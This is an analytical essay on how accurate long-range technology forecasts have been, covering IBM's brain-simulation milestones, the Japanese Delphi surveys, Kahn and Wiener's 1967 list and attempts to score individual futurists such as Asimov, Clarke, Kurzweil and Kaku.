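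Modha's model was less crude than it seemed from the letter. Its synapses could change in strength, and much of its wiring followed statistics from a study of the cat's cortex. When the team stimulated the model, activity spread in a pattern that Modha described as remarkably similar to recordings from real brains. Scientific American was unimpressed by both men's models, which lacked senses and muscles and produced activity that looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's waking behaviour.

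The two men were applying different tests. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a rival SyNAPSE team, told IEEE Spectrum that spreading such a large model almost evenly over 147,000 processors was impressive. That is the relevant achievement for a computing prize, but Markram wanted biological detail. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, explained that neuroscience had no agreed basic unit, so nobody could settle the argument. The essential part of a brain might be the neuron, the ion channel or something smaller still. Three years before IBM reached human scale, specialists already disagreed about what such a result would mean.

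### 530 billion neurons

In November 2012, *1014* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) described a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. The report's title stands for 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. The simulation ran on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Sequoia had almost 1.6 million processor cores, well over the 880,000 processors that IBM had expected to need by 2019.

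The team built the network from copies of one small unit, the *neurosynaptic core*, which it was also developing as a chip. Each core has 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses:

2.084 billion cores × 256 ≈ 530 billion neurons

2.084 billion cores × 65,536 ≈ 137 trillion synapses

These were point neurons again. The program updated them once per simulated millisecond, and they lost a little of their charge each time. The team divided the cores among 77 regions and connected the regions according to a map of the macaque brain. The connections within each region were random.

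IBM reached a human number of synapses only by using six times as many neurons as a human brain has. Each IBM neuron had 256 synapses, while a human neuron has about 1,200 on average (100 trillion divided by 86 billion). IBM also used simpler parts than in 2009. The forecast for 2019 had allowed about 20 bytes of memory per synapse (4 petabytes for 200 trillion synapses), but Sequoia had at most 11.

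The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so each test, which covered half a second of activity, took about 13 minutes. Wong and colleagues measured how well the program used the supercomputer and reported no behaviour. They wrote, "we have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain", and said they had simulated a new computer design at the size DARPA had asked for. Modha nevertheless wrote that the run fulfilled "a core vision" of the SyNAPSE project.

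Other scientists judged simulations by more than the neuron count. In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich research centre in Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, taking 40 minutes for each second of activity. IBM's network had about 300 times as many neurons. Yet Mirani, in *Why we're a long way from computers that really work like the human brain*, noted that the German run was called "the largest general neuronal network simulation to date" because its model was more sophisticated. Diesmann thought a fully working simulation of the brain was a decade or two away.

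### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

Kelly's promise was about a machine with low power use, so a supercomputer simulation could not fulfil it. The candidate was TrueNorth, a chip that IBM was building from the same neurosynaptic cores. IBM had committed to a chip with 1,024 cores, but according to Modha (2014) the team decided in November 2011 to make it four times larger. The finished chip had 256 million synapses and a million neurons, up from 256 neurons on a chip three years earlier.

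Modha reported that TrueNorth used less than 100 milliwatts. Ten thousand such chips would have met DARPA's target of 10 billion neurons within its limit of one kilowatt, but with only 2.6 trillion synapses instead of 100 trillion. To match the number of synapses in a human brain, IBM would have needed about 390,000 chips, drawing up to 39 kilowatts. That is less than half of Watson's 85 kilowatts, so Kelly's power target was plausible by this estimate. The estimate leaves out the power needed to send signals between chips, which could be large in a machine of that size.

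IBM never built anything close to it. Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, presented a system of 64 chips with 64 million neurons as the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built. The system had one neuron for every 1,300 in a human brain, and Kelly's deadline was then little more than two years away.

The company then changed direction. Its next chip, NorthPole, came out in 2023 and runs the artificial neural networks used in ordinary AI products. Modha said of the chip in 2025, "We are driven not so much by neuroscience." That November IBM described a system of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts and can run three copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters. IBM reports the system's calculations per second and response time, but not a number of simulated neurons. Modha has since left to found a startup.

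Other organisations have built larger brain-inspired machines. In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which is about the size of a microwave oven and has 1.15 billion neurons. All About Industries lists 128 billion synapses and a maximum power of 2.6 kilowatts. At full capacity Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, but Intel did not design it to model brains. China's Darwin Monkey overtook it in 2025. Darwin Monkey has 960 chips and uses about 2 kilowatts, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Sify gives it more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, about 2% of the neurons and 0.1% of the synapses in a human brain.

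News in 2026 has been more about speed and sales than size. In July, Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reported on a Peking University chip that its makers say can model complex brain structures in real time. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, described a German company that has installed 12 racks of brain-inspired chips. The company promotes the chips as skipping unnecessary work when they run AI models, so it is competing in the same market as NorthPole.

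### Scoring IBM's promises

No single machine passes every test that IBM's statements suggest. The 2012 simulation and Hala Point fail in nearly opposite ways.

| Test | 2012 simulation | Hala Point (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses | Met: 530 billion and 137 trillion | Missed: 1.15 billion and 128 billion |
| Speed: at least real time | Missed: 1,542 times too slow | Met: up to 20 times faster |
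| Power: much less than 85 kilowatts | Missed | Met: 2.6 kilowatts at most |
| Function: does what a brain does | Missed: no behaviour reported | Missed: built for AI tasks such as speech and video |

The verdict on the 2012 run's power use is inferred from the 2009 simulation. Gizmodo's *It Takes 147,456 PowerPC Processors To Out-Think a Single Stupid Cat Brain* put that simulation's power use at a million watts. Sequoia had more than ten times as many cores, so to stay under 85 kilowatts, each core would have had to use about 1/125 as much power as a core did in 2009.

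Modha's claim about 2019 can be scored as either a hit or a miss. If "human-scale" refers to the number of neurons and synapses, IBM met the milestone in 2012, seven years early, with a delay ratio of 0.3. But Modha had also written "near real-time", and the 2012 run took 13 minutes to simulate half a second. The later 86-billion-neuron model by Lu and colleagues was still at least 65 times too slow. On its full wording the claim is a miss, unless a judge excuses it because Modha said only that such a simulation "may become possible".

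Kelly's promise is easier to score, despite the poor reporting. It required a brain's worth of neurons and low power use in the same machine. No such machine existed in October 2021, and there was still none by December 2026, so the delay ratio is at least 1.5. The promise would remain unmet even at DARPA's lower figure of 10 billion neurons, because Darwin Monkey has only about a fifth of that.

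Holding IBM to the test of function would be unfair, because Kelly is not on record as promising a machine that thinks, and Modha repeatedly denied having built one. That expectation came mostly from headlines about an "artificial human brain". A machine also doesn't have to be brain-like to pass such a test, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue showed in 1997. The NorthPole system can answer questions in fluent English, which is closer to what those headlines led readers to expect than anything the 530 billion simulated neurons did.

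## Counting hits in organised technology forecasts

Blue Brain and IBM made far too few promises to calculate a hit rate. Organised forecasts provide larger samples because a group writes down many predictions at once, and someone scores the whole list decades later. Since the list is written before anyone knows the outcomes, it includes the predictions that failed. Hit rates still range from 10% to 84%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what judges count as success.

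### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked how many had arrived.

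*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored the forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each one from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 a plain mistake, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this measure.

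Averaging the judges' ratings can produce odd results. If five judges rate a forecast 2 and three rate it 3, most of the panel thinks it has come true, but it fails because the average is 2.4. If four rate it 1 and four rate it 3, it passes with an average of exactly 2, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser concedes that averaging such ratings is technically wrong, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. The judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to the home, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

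Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, and computers and communications. Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computing or communications: cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and the satellite broadcasts. Of the four worst, two predicted human hibernation, one predicted the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and one predicted a cheap missile defence. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in an underlying technology, where falling costs let more people build on it. IBM's forecast of a human-scale simulation relied on such a trend, and the simulation reached that scale years early.

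Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than the result justified. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Those odds mean probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have given innovations on the first list a probability above 83%.

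A Brier score shows how costly that confidence was. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% came true, their score is:

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a gentler reading, in which "a great likelihood" means as little as 65%. This improves the score to 0.29, still worse than answering 50% throughout. He finds it most natural to read hundreds of the book's statements as predictions, although the two men's best defence is the book's disclaimer that it is not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future".

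### How Japan's surveys work

Japan has a much larger record. The government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth one. No other country has an unbroken series, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011). NISTEP added the results of a twelfth survey in 2025 (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*).

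These are *Delphi surveys*, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. In Japan the procedure has three main steps:

1. Panels of specialists write short descriptions of possible developments, called topics. One from 1992 is "Development of an HIV vaccine".
2. Experts say how important each topic is and when they expect it to happen, within a horizon of about 30 years.
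3. The same experts see how the others answered and may change their minds. The median answer from the second round becomes the forecast year, which for the HIV vaccine was 2003.

The first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, contain 4,320 topics, and each drew between 1,316 and 2,482 responses. Those response numbers are normal for large Delphi surveys. *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) puts the average at about 2,000 participants.

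NISTEP also checks its old surveys. When it prepared the ninth survey in 2009, it divided the topics of the first five surveys among twelve panels of experts. Each panel classified its topics as fully, partially or not realised. According to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (Yokoo, 2010), the panels decided by consensus. A topic counted as partially realised if part of it had come true, or if it had come true on one interpretation but not another.

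### Between 18% and 71%

The panels found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least partially. Yokoo considers this evidence that the surveys are reasonably reliable. She points out that nobody should expect 100%, because some topics are deliberately ambitious and others describe rival technologies that could not all succeed.

In separate assessments 17 or 18 years after each survey, panels reached less favourable verdicts. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the shares of topics that were fully realised, partly realised and not realised. In the table below, the number of topics in each survey comes from Yokoo, and the bottom row weights the surveys by those numbers. The last column counts each partly realised topic as half a success.

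| Survey | Topics | Full | Partial | Not realised | Hit rate if partial counts | Hit rate if partial counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% | 53% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% | 46% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% | 44% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% | 39% |
| All five | 4,320 | 18% | 53% | 29% | 71% | 44% |

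Counting partly realised topics as hits raises the hit rate from 18% to 71%. The 1971 survey has the highest share of fully realised topics but the lowest hit rate when partial successes are included. Anyone who quotes the 70% figure should therefore say that about three quarters of those successes were only partial at the time of the first check.

Yokoo reports that the share of fully realised topics grows over the decades as partial successes become complete, but the failed 30% does not shrink. Those topics seem either impossible within a few decades or obsolete, and NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) adds that some may develop into something other than the original idea. The two sets of verdicts are consistent with this. By 2009 the topics in the 1971 survey had had another 20 years to be realised, and the overall rate was still about 70%.

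### Why full realisation fell

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the panels' questions as well as worse forecasting by Japan's experts. The Institute for Future Engineering sorted the topics by how soon the experts expected them, and short-term topics fell from 24% of the 1971 survey to 2% of the 1992 survey. Yokoo found that topics with early expected dates came true more often, so a survey with hardly any of them should score worse after 17 years. The change also makes the later surveys less useful for judging ten-year predictions, because the most comparable topics had nearly disappeared.

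The same study sorted the topics into four stages that resemble the four meanings of "arrived". Topics about understanding how something works rose from 1% of the 1971 survey to 6% of the 1992 survey, and those about widespread use from 19% to 27%. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineers. It is also hard to judge, so panels often settle for "partially realised".

Neither change explains the whole decline. The 1977 survey had more short-term topics than the 1971 survey, 32% against 24%, yet a smaller share came fully true. The 1982 survey had the largest share of topics about widespread use, 31%, and did almost as well as the 1977 survey. The experts may also have become worse forecasters, or the panels may have become stricter, but the published percentages don't show which.

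Hit rates also varied by field. According to Yokoo, environment, safety, health and the life sciences had high hit rates when partial success counted. Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, in line with Albright's list, while transport and energy did badly on both measures. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and in medicine and health it accounted for at least three quarters of failures. In energy, transport, construction and space, cost was often just as important.

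The panels blamed rival technologies for about 30% of the unrealised communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys. Experts in 1992 expected almost every country to have joined an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, by 2004, but other technology made it unnecessary. They also expected people to be able to search an electronic library of books, pictures and films by 2005. The panels counted that as at least partially realised, although no survey had used the word "internet". A topic could still be realised after the technology changed only if it described a service rather than naming the equipment. Skorman's prediction about downloaded films raised the same problem, because Netflix streamed them instead.

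### Why the figures say little about timing

Each topic has a forecast year, but the panels never compared these years with the actual ones, so the surveys do not show how late technologies arrive. Yokoo explains that the year in which a topic came true is often hard to determine.

As a result, a forecast that comes true late still counts as a hit. In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide real-time network for booking transport and hotels by 1980. If it had come in 2005, the wait would have been 34 years instead of nine, a delay ratio of 3.8, and the panels in 2009 would still have counted it as a hit. Requiring every topic to be both complete and on time could only have reduced the number of hits.

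The count can also understate accuracy, because a topic can count as unrealised before its forecast date has passed. The 1992 survey contained 46 life-science topics with forecast years after 2010. By the end of 2009, the panels considered 29 of them at least partially realised. The other 17 counted as failures, although none was due yet. Excluding topics that were not yet due would raise the hit rate and excluding late arrivals would lower it, but it is impossible to tell which correction is larger without knowing the years in which topics were realised.

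Even a perfect set of forecast years would not produce a high punctual hit rate, because each forecast year is a median, and half of the experts who gave a date expected the topic later. If their opinions were a good guide to the real chances, about half of the topics would arrive after their forecast year. Yokoo is more cautious about the median. She thinks the 2000 date that the 1971 survey gave for cloning animals from body cells shows little more than that about half the experts thought it possible in the long run.

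Cloning is also Yokoo's main example of a breakthrough that a Delphi survey missed. Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, three years before the date forecast in the 1971 survey. NISTEP had just finished polling experts for its sixth survey, and they had forecast the cloning of livestock from body cells for 2015. Yokoo points out that a median does not show the few respondents who foresee a breakthrough. But in the Japanese original, the sixth survey's topic concerned practical use, which a single sheep in a laboratory did not demonstrate. The 1971 forecast was closer for the laboratory result, with a delay ratio of 0.9.

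About 17 years after each survey, the panels judged that 20–30% of the topics forecast for later years had already been realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came more than five years early, nine of them in the life sciences or medicine. All 13 were only partly realised, and some of the verdicts look generous. In 2009, the panels decided that both AI "that mimics the thought process in the brain" and a balance in the earth's heat budget through human effort had been partly realised. Such early arrivals are weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.

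### Milestones that stay ten or fifteen years away

Because NISTEP often repeats a topic, the surveys also show what experts do when a forecast fails, and Yokoo gives several examples. Subtracting the survey year from the forecast year shows how far off the milestone seemed each time.

| Topic | 1971 | 1977 | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control across a large city | 12 years | 19 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
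| Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | – | 16 | 17 or 21 | 15 or 18 | 15 or 19 |
| Large amorphous silicon solar cells with over 20% efficiency | – | – | – | 11 | 12 |

Two numbers appear where a survey put the same topic to both medical and life-science experts. In 1971 the experts thought city-wide traffic control was 12 years away, and in 1992 their successors thought it was 11. The goal changed a little between surveys, and the panels gave the 1982 version partial credit. Over 32 years, experts kept placing the cancer topic about the same number of years ahead. In the ninth survey, from 2009, they expected a drug against the spread of cancer by 2023 and its general clinical use by 2032.

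The solar-cell topic ran unchanged from 1987 to 2005 and never came true. The ninth survey then replaced it with a topic about cheap, large, thin-film cells with the same efficiency, without specifying the material. A future judge could record a hit for this easier goal, much as Blue Brain declared success after its target had moved to mouse brains.

Repeated topics also affect the hit rate. Most of the unrealised topics that Yokoo lists in her table of non-technical failures appeared in more than one survey, so a single unsolved problem can count as several misses. Successes recur too, since every survey included some kind of online service. The number of separate tests is therefore much smaller than the total of 4,320 topics.

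### The newer surveys

NISTEP has since hired the Institute for Future Engineering to check the surveys of the late 1990s and early 2000s more systematically. The results appeared in Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. According to the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), the check covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier judges had called unrealised.

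The institute first searched press releases and news reports for evidence that each topic had come true. If the evidence was inconclusive, it surveyed NISTEP's network of experts online. People with experience of the forecasting surveys then reviewed the verdicts in meetings and interviews. This method improves on a panel that relies on memory because readers can check the press releases.

The result was again about 70%, including partial successes. The leftovers from the fifth survey make the comparison with earlier checks slightly unfair, because every one of them had already failed once. If none had come true since, the rate for the newer topics would be 77%:

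0.70 × 1,596 ÷ (1,596 − 147) = 0.77

If all of them had, the figure would be 67%. Either way, the newer surveys did about as well as the older ones on the lenient measure.

The institute's scoring guide lists three kinds of partial success for that measure: some of several items have come true, the topic's definition is unclear but it has come true "to some extent", or the topic has come true in part but not completely. Under the second, a vaguely worded topic can earn credit because nobody can say what would have counted as failure.

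### An attempt to score the dates

The studies so far tested whether something had happened. To find out whether long-range forecasts got the date right, Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins, *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* (2018), from the consultancy BryceTech. According to Open Philanthropy, the researchers registered their plan in advance and aimed for at least 400 checkable forecasts made ten or more years ahead. They published spreadsheets of every source, forecast and piece of evidence. They modelled their work on Fye and colleagues (2013), which Open Philanthropy had chosen for its unusually transparent method.

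Mullins treated each forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in about a certain year, and accepted an error of up to 30%, which would allow 3.6 years either way for a forecast 12 years ahead. That rule is sensible for a statement such as "the first HIV vaccine will arrive in 2003", but many forecasts are not about when an event will first happen.

A 1975 forecast was that NASA-style deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have two 64-metre antennas and one of 26 metres in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but the study recorded a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

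Other forecasts benefited from the rule. One was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and another was that the world's population would stay below seven billion. Neither was about when something would first happen, yet the study gave many such forecasts a timing error of zero. It then compared the overall hit rate with that of random guesses about timing, which makes no sense for these forecasts. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the work, advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

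The table compares the studies by what their judges accepted.

| Forecasts | Number | Who judged | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | 100 | Eight experts | Average rating of 2 or lower after 2000 | About 45% |
| Japan, 1971–1992 | 4,320 | Expert panels | Fully realised after 17 or 18 years | 18% |
| The same topics | 4,320 | Expert panels | Fully or partially realised after 17 or 18 years | 71% |
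| The same topics | 4,320 | Twelve expert panels | Fully or partially realised by 2009 | About 70% |
| Japan, sixth and seventh surveys, with failures from the fifth | 1,596 | Evidence search, online survey and experts | Fully or partially realised about 20 years or more later | About 70% |
| Mullins's collection | 400 or more planned | BryceTech | First happened within 30% of the forecast time | Unreliable because of the timing rule |

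The hit rates for Kahn and Wiener and for Japan do not show who forecast better. Albright's judges had no category for partial success, so they had to count each borderline case as a hit or a miss. Counting each of Japan's partial successes as half a hit gives 44%, almost the same as Albright's 45%, but the choice of half is arbitrary.

### Do such exercises teach anything?

Luke Muehlhauser, who assessed Kahn and Wiener's list, also wrote the Open Philanthropy review of long-range forecasting. He looked for studies that scored large collections of old forecasts and concluded that it was "difficult to learn much of value" from these studies. He names four, by Albright, Fye and colleagues, Kott and Perconti (2018, on military technology), and Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011, on a Delphi survey). He thinks all four share many of the same faults. Japan's surveys are the strongest challenge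 to his argument because they are large and NISTEP has repeatedly revisited them.

Muehlhauser's complaint about vague wording applies equally to Japan's forecasts. One of his examples is a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access", which could be true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Japan's panels dealt with such vagueness by giving partial credit. The strict and lenient hit rates differ by 53 percentage points, which shows how much depends on the judge, although part of the gap comes from topics that were clearly worded but only half finished.

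He also objects that forecasters rarely state probabilities. NISTEP does not ask for them either, but for each topic it publishes the years by which a quarter, half and three quarters of the answers fell. If that spread reflected the real uncertainty, about half of the topics that came true would have done so between the first and third of those years. Anyone who found the actual dates could test this. However, the second round of a Delphi survey encourages people to move towards the majority, which narrows the spread even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

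Muehlhauser's third complaint is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions, and nobody asked ordinary people in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's innovations were. Japan's surveys allow a rough comparison without such a poll. After about 17 years, 20–30% of the topics that experts had expected to take longer had come true, at least partially. The rate across all topics was about 71%, so it must have been higher among the topics already due. If the experts' dates had been uninformative, the two groups would have come true at about the same rate.

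This is the best evidence in these studies that long-range technology forecasts contain information, though about the order in which technologies arrive rather than the exact year. However, the panels could see the forecast years, which may have influenced them. The difference was also much smaller in the life sciences, where 63% of the topics not yet due had come true. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early.

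Finally, Muehlhauser doubts that the forecasters tried very hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the best-known forecasting exercises checked the results afterwards, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. Japan is an exception, since its government has checked earlier surveys since the fifth survey. But the panels score topics rather than individual experts, so an expert who fills in the form carelessly faces no penalty.

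His objections are strongest against using these hit rates as probabilities for a particular new claim. The 18% and the 71% come from topics that a panel wrote and thousands of experts dated, whereas Markram and IBM were predicting the success of their own projects, with funding or sales at stake. The surveys also cannot show which methods work, because the topics, experts and judges all changed from one survey to the next.

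Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these faults in a study of political and economic forecasts, published in 2005. Tetlock's questions had precise answers, and his experts gave a probability for each. On average, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for longer forecasts. Most of the longer forecasts looked only three to five years ahead.

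## Scoring the predictions of individual futurists

Most ten-year predictions reach the public under one person's name, and surveys of anonymous experts cannot show whether that person is worth listening to. A judge can collect one futurist's predictions and calculate the share that came true. Two attempts to do this in 2022 reached opposite verdicts. The research consultancy Arb found that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke had been right almost half the time, mostly about events 30 or more years ahead. The software engineer Dan Luu scored a group of well-known futurists and found that none had been right more than 10% of the time.

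### Arb's three novelists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb's study. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein by looking up "the Big Three of science fiction", a phrase he remembered.

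Arb gathered 475 files of the three men's essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. It searched the files for predictions, using software and human readers, and dropped any unrelated to technology. Graders gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for a prescient claim with no existing trend to base it on.

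Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them a deadline based on the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. In 1960, for example, Clarke wrote that surgeons would certainly one day operate "a world away from their patients". Arb gave this prediction a deadline of 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery was "Rare and dodgy".

Karnofsky's hit rates cover predictions at least 30 years ahead and leave out the ambiguous cases. The table also shows the rates with those cases counted as misses. The last two columns leave them out. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

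| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they are misses | Technology only | Difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 41% | 6% |

In his text, Karnofsky rounds these scores to about half for Asimov and Clarke and 35% for Heinlein. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein struck Karnofsky as "pretty unserious", because many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as the absence of time travel. Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine", but said he had no clear benchmark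 for this and that other readers might disagree. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

All three writers predicted what technology would be able to do better than how it would affect the economy or culture. Without the purely technological predictions, the hit rates fall to 32% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein. *Futurism's Track Record*, an older forum post based on reading many old predictions, reports a similar impression that futurists were fairly good at judging what would be feasible, but poor at foreseeing social consequences and often too optimistic about dates.

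Karnofsky's way of choosing the three may still have favoured good forecasters. One reader of his post pointed out that a novelist whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous would have had trouble becoming one of the Big Three.

### Luu's futurists

Luu also wanted to score people he had not picked for their success, so he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He could calculate an accuracy percentage for only three of them. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score, and most of Gerard O'Neill's were about 2081. For comparison, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits introduces bias.

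| Person | How chosen | Hit rate | Main method, in Luu's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia's list | 3% | Assuming exponential progress in computing, biotechnology and anything "quantum" |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Assuming exponential growth in almost everything |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Wikipedia's list | 10% | Extending existing trends |
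| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Luu's memory | 50% | Knowing the software industry from inside |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Luu's memory | 100% | Betting against other people's extreme claims |

Luu graded claims as written. If a claim joined several things with "and", all of them had to come true, and near misses counted as wrong. He excluded claims that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong. He also marked a claim wrong if its context implied that a technology would be everywhere but it was only available. In 1997 Kaku predicted that by 2020 we would speak to our appliances and they would speak back. Luu called this "directionally pretty good" but scored it as wrong.

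Kaku's 3% comes from very few claims. Luu stopped about halfway through Kaku's book *Visions*, and he says the score would be 6% if he gave one prediction full credit instead of half. Those two percentages imply that he graded only 16 to 18 claims and gave credit to just that one, so another fully correct prediction would have roughly tripled the score.

Luu associates failure most with applying one or two big ideas to every subject without knowing the subject well. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Knowing the trend was not always enough either. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at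 home by 2005.

The successful forecasters knew their fields in detail and studied their own mistakes. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than Windows, and they criticised themselves in internal memos for what they had failed to predict. But Steve Ballmer, who later ran the company, had equally good information and was still wrong when he said that the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining a significant market share.

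This is weak evidence about forecasting methods, because Luu already knew who had been right when he chose the comparison group. Yegge also had an easier task than Kaku, since most of Yegge's nine predictions were about his own industry five to ten years ahead.

### One claim under both sets of rules

In an essay written in 1949 and printed in Galaxy in 1952, Heinlein predicted, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, 12 years after Heinlein wrote the essay, yet Arb marked the prediction wrong.

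In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a reader called simon objected that the sentence doesn't mention mass travel. Arb's data collector replied that the context does. Just before the prediction, a couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt who lives on the Moon, and the husband tells his wife she will go there too when she is old and frail. Simon looked up the passage and agreed that it suggested mass travel, though he thought Heinlein could still have defended the literal reading.

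Luu did not grade Heinlein, but under his rules this prediction could be a hit or a miss. It is a hit if read literally. If context counts against it, as it did for Kaku's talking appliances, it is a miss, which was also Arb's verdict. Strict grading is therefore not always harsher, because a literal reading can also make a prediction count as a hit.

The two sets of rules differ more clearly on other claims:

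| Claim | Arb's grade | Grade under Luu's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Heinlein, 1949: space travel in much less than 50 years | Miss | Hit as written, miss in context |
| Heinlein, 1949: an electronic "brain" will control all aircraft across a continent | Hit, later changed to ambiguous | Miss |
| Clarke, 1960: "we may one day have machines" that assemble solid objects from atoms up | Hit, as 3D printing | Not graded, because of "may" |
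| Clarke, 1986: we should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots | Hit | Not graded, because it predicts nothing definite |

Arb changed its grade for the aircraft claim after simon, who wanted a full miss, objected that autopilots are not a central computer. The difference matters because Karnofsky's hit rate excludes ambiguous cases, while Luu's counts them as failures. Arb's grader noted that Clarke's claim about military robots was "almost too vague to mean anything" but still gave it full marks.

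The judges also had to decide how many predictions a passage contains. Arb split one sentence in Clarke's 1986 book, about the jobs robots would do by 2019, into at least five predictions. Four were hits, including undersea exploration and heavy construction, and one was a miss. Luu combined Kaku's many failed predictions about almost free microprocessors into a single miss, which made Kaku's record look better than it would have under Arb's way of counting.

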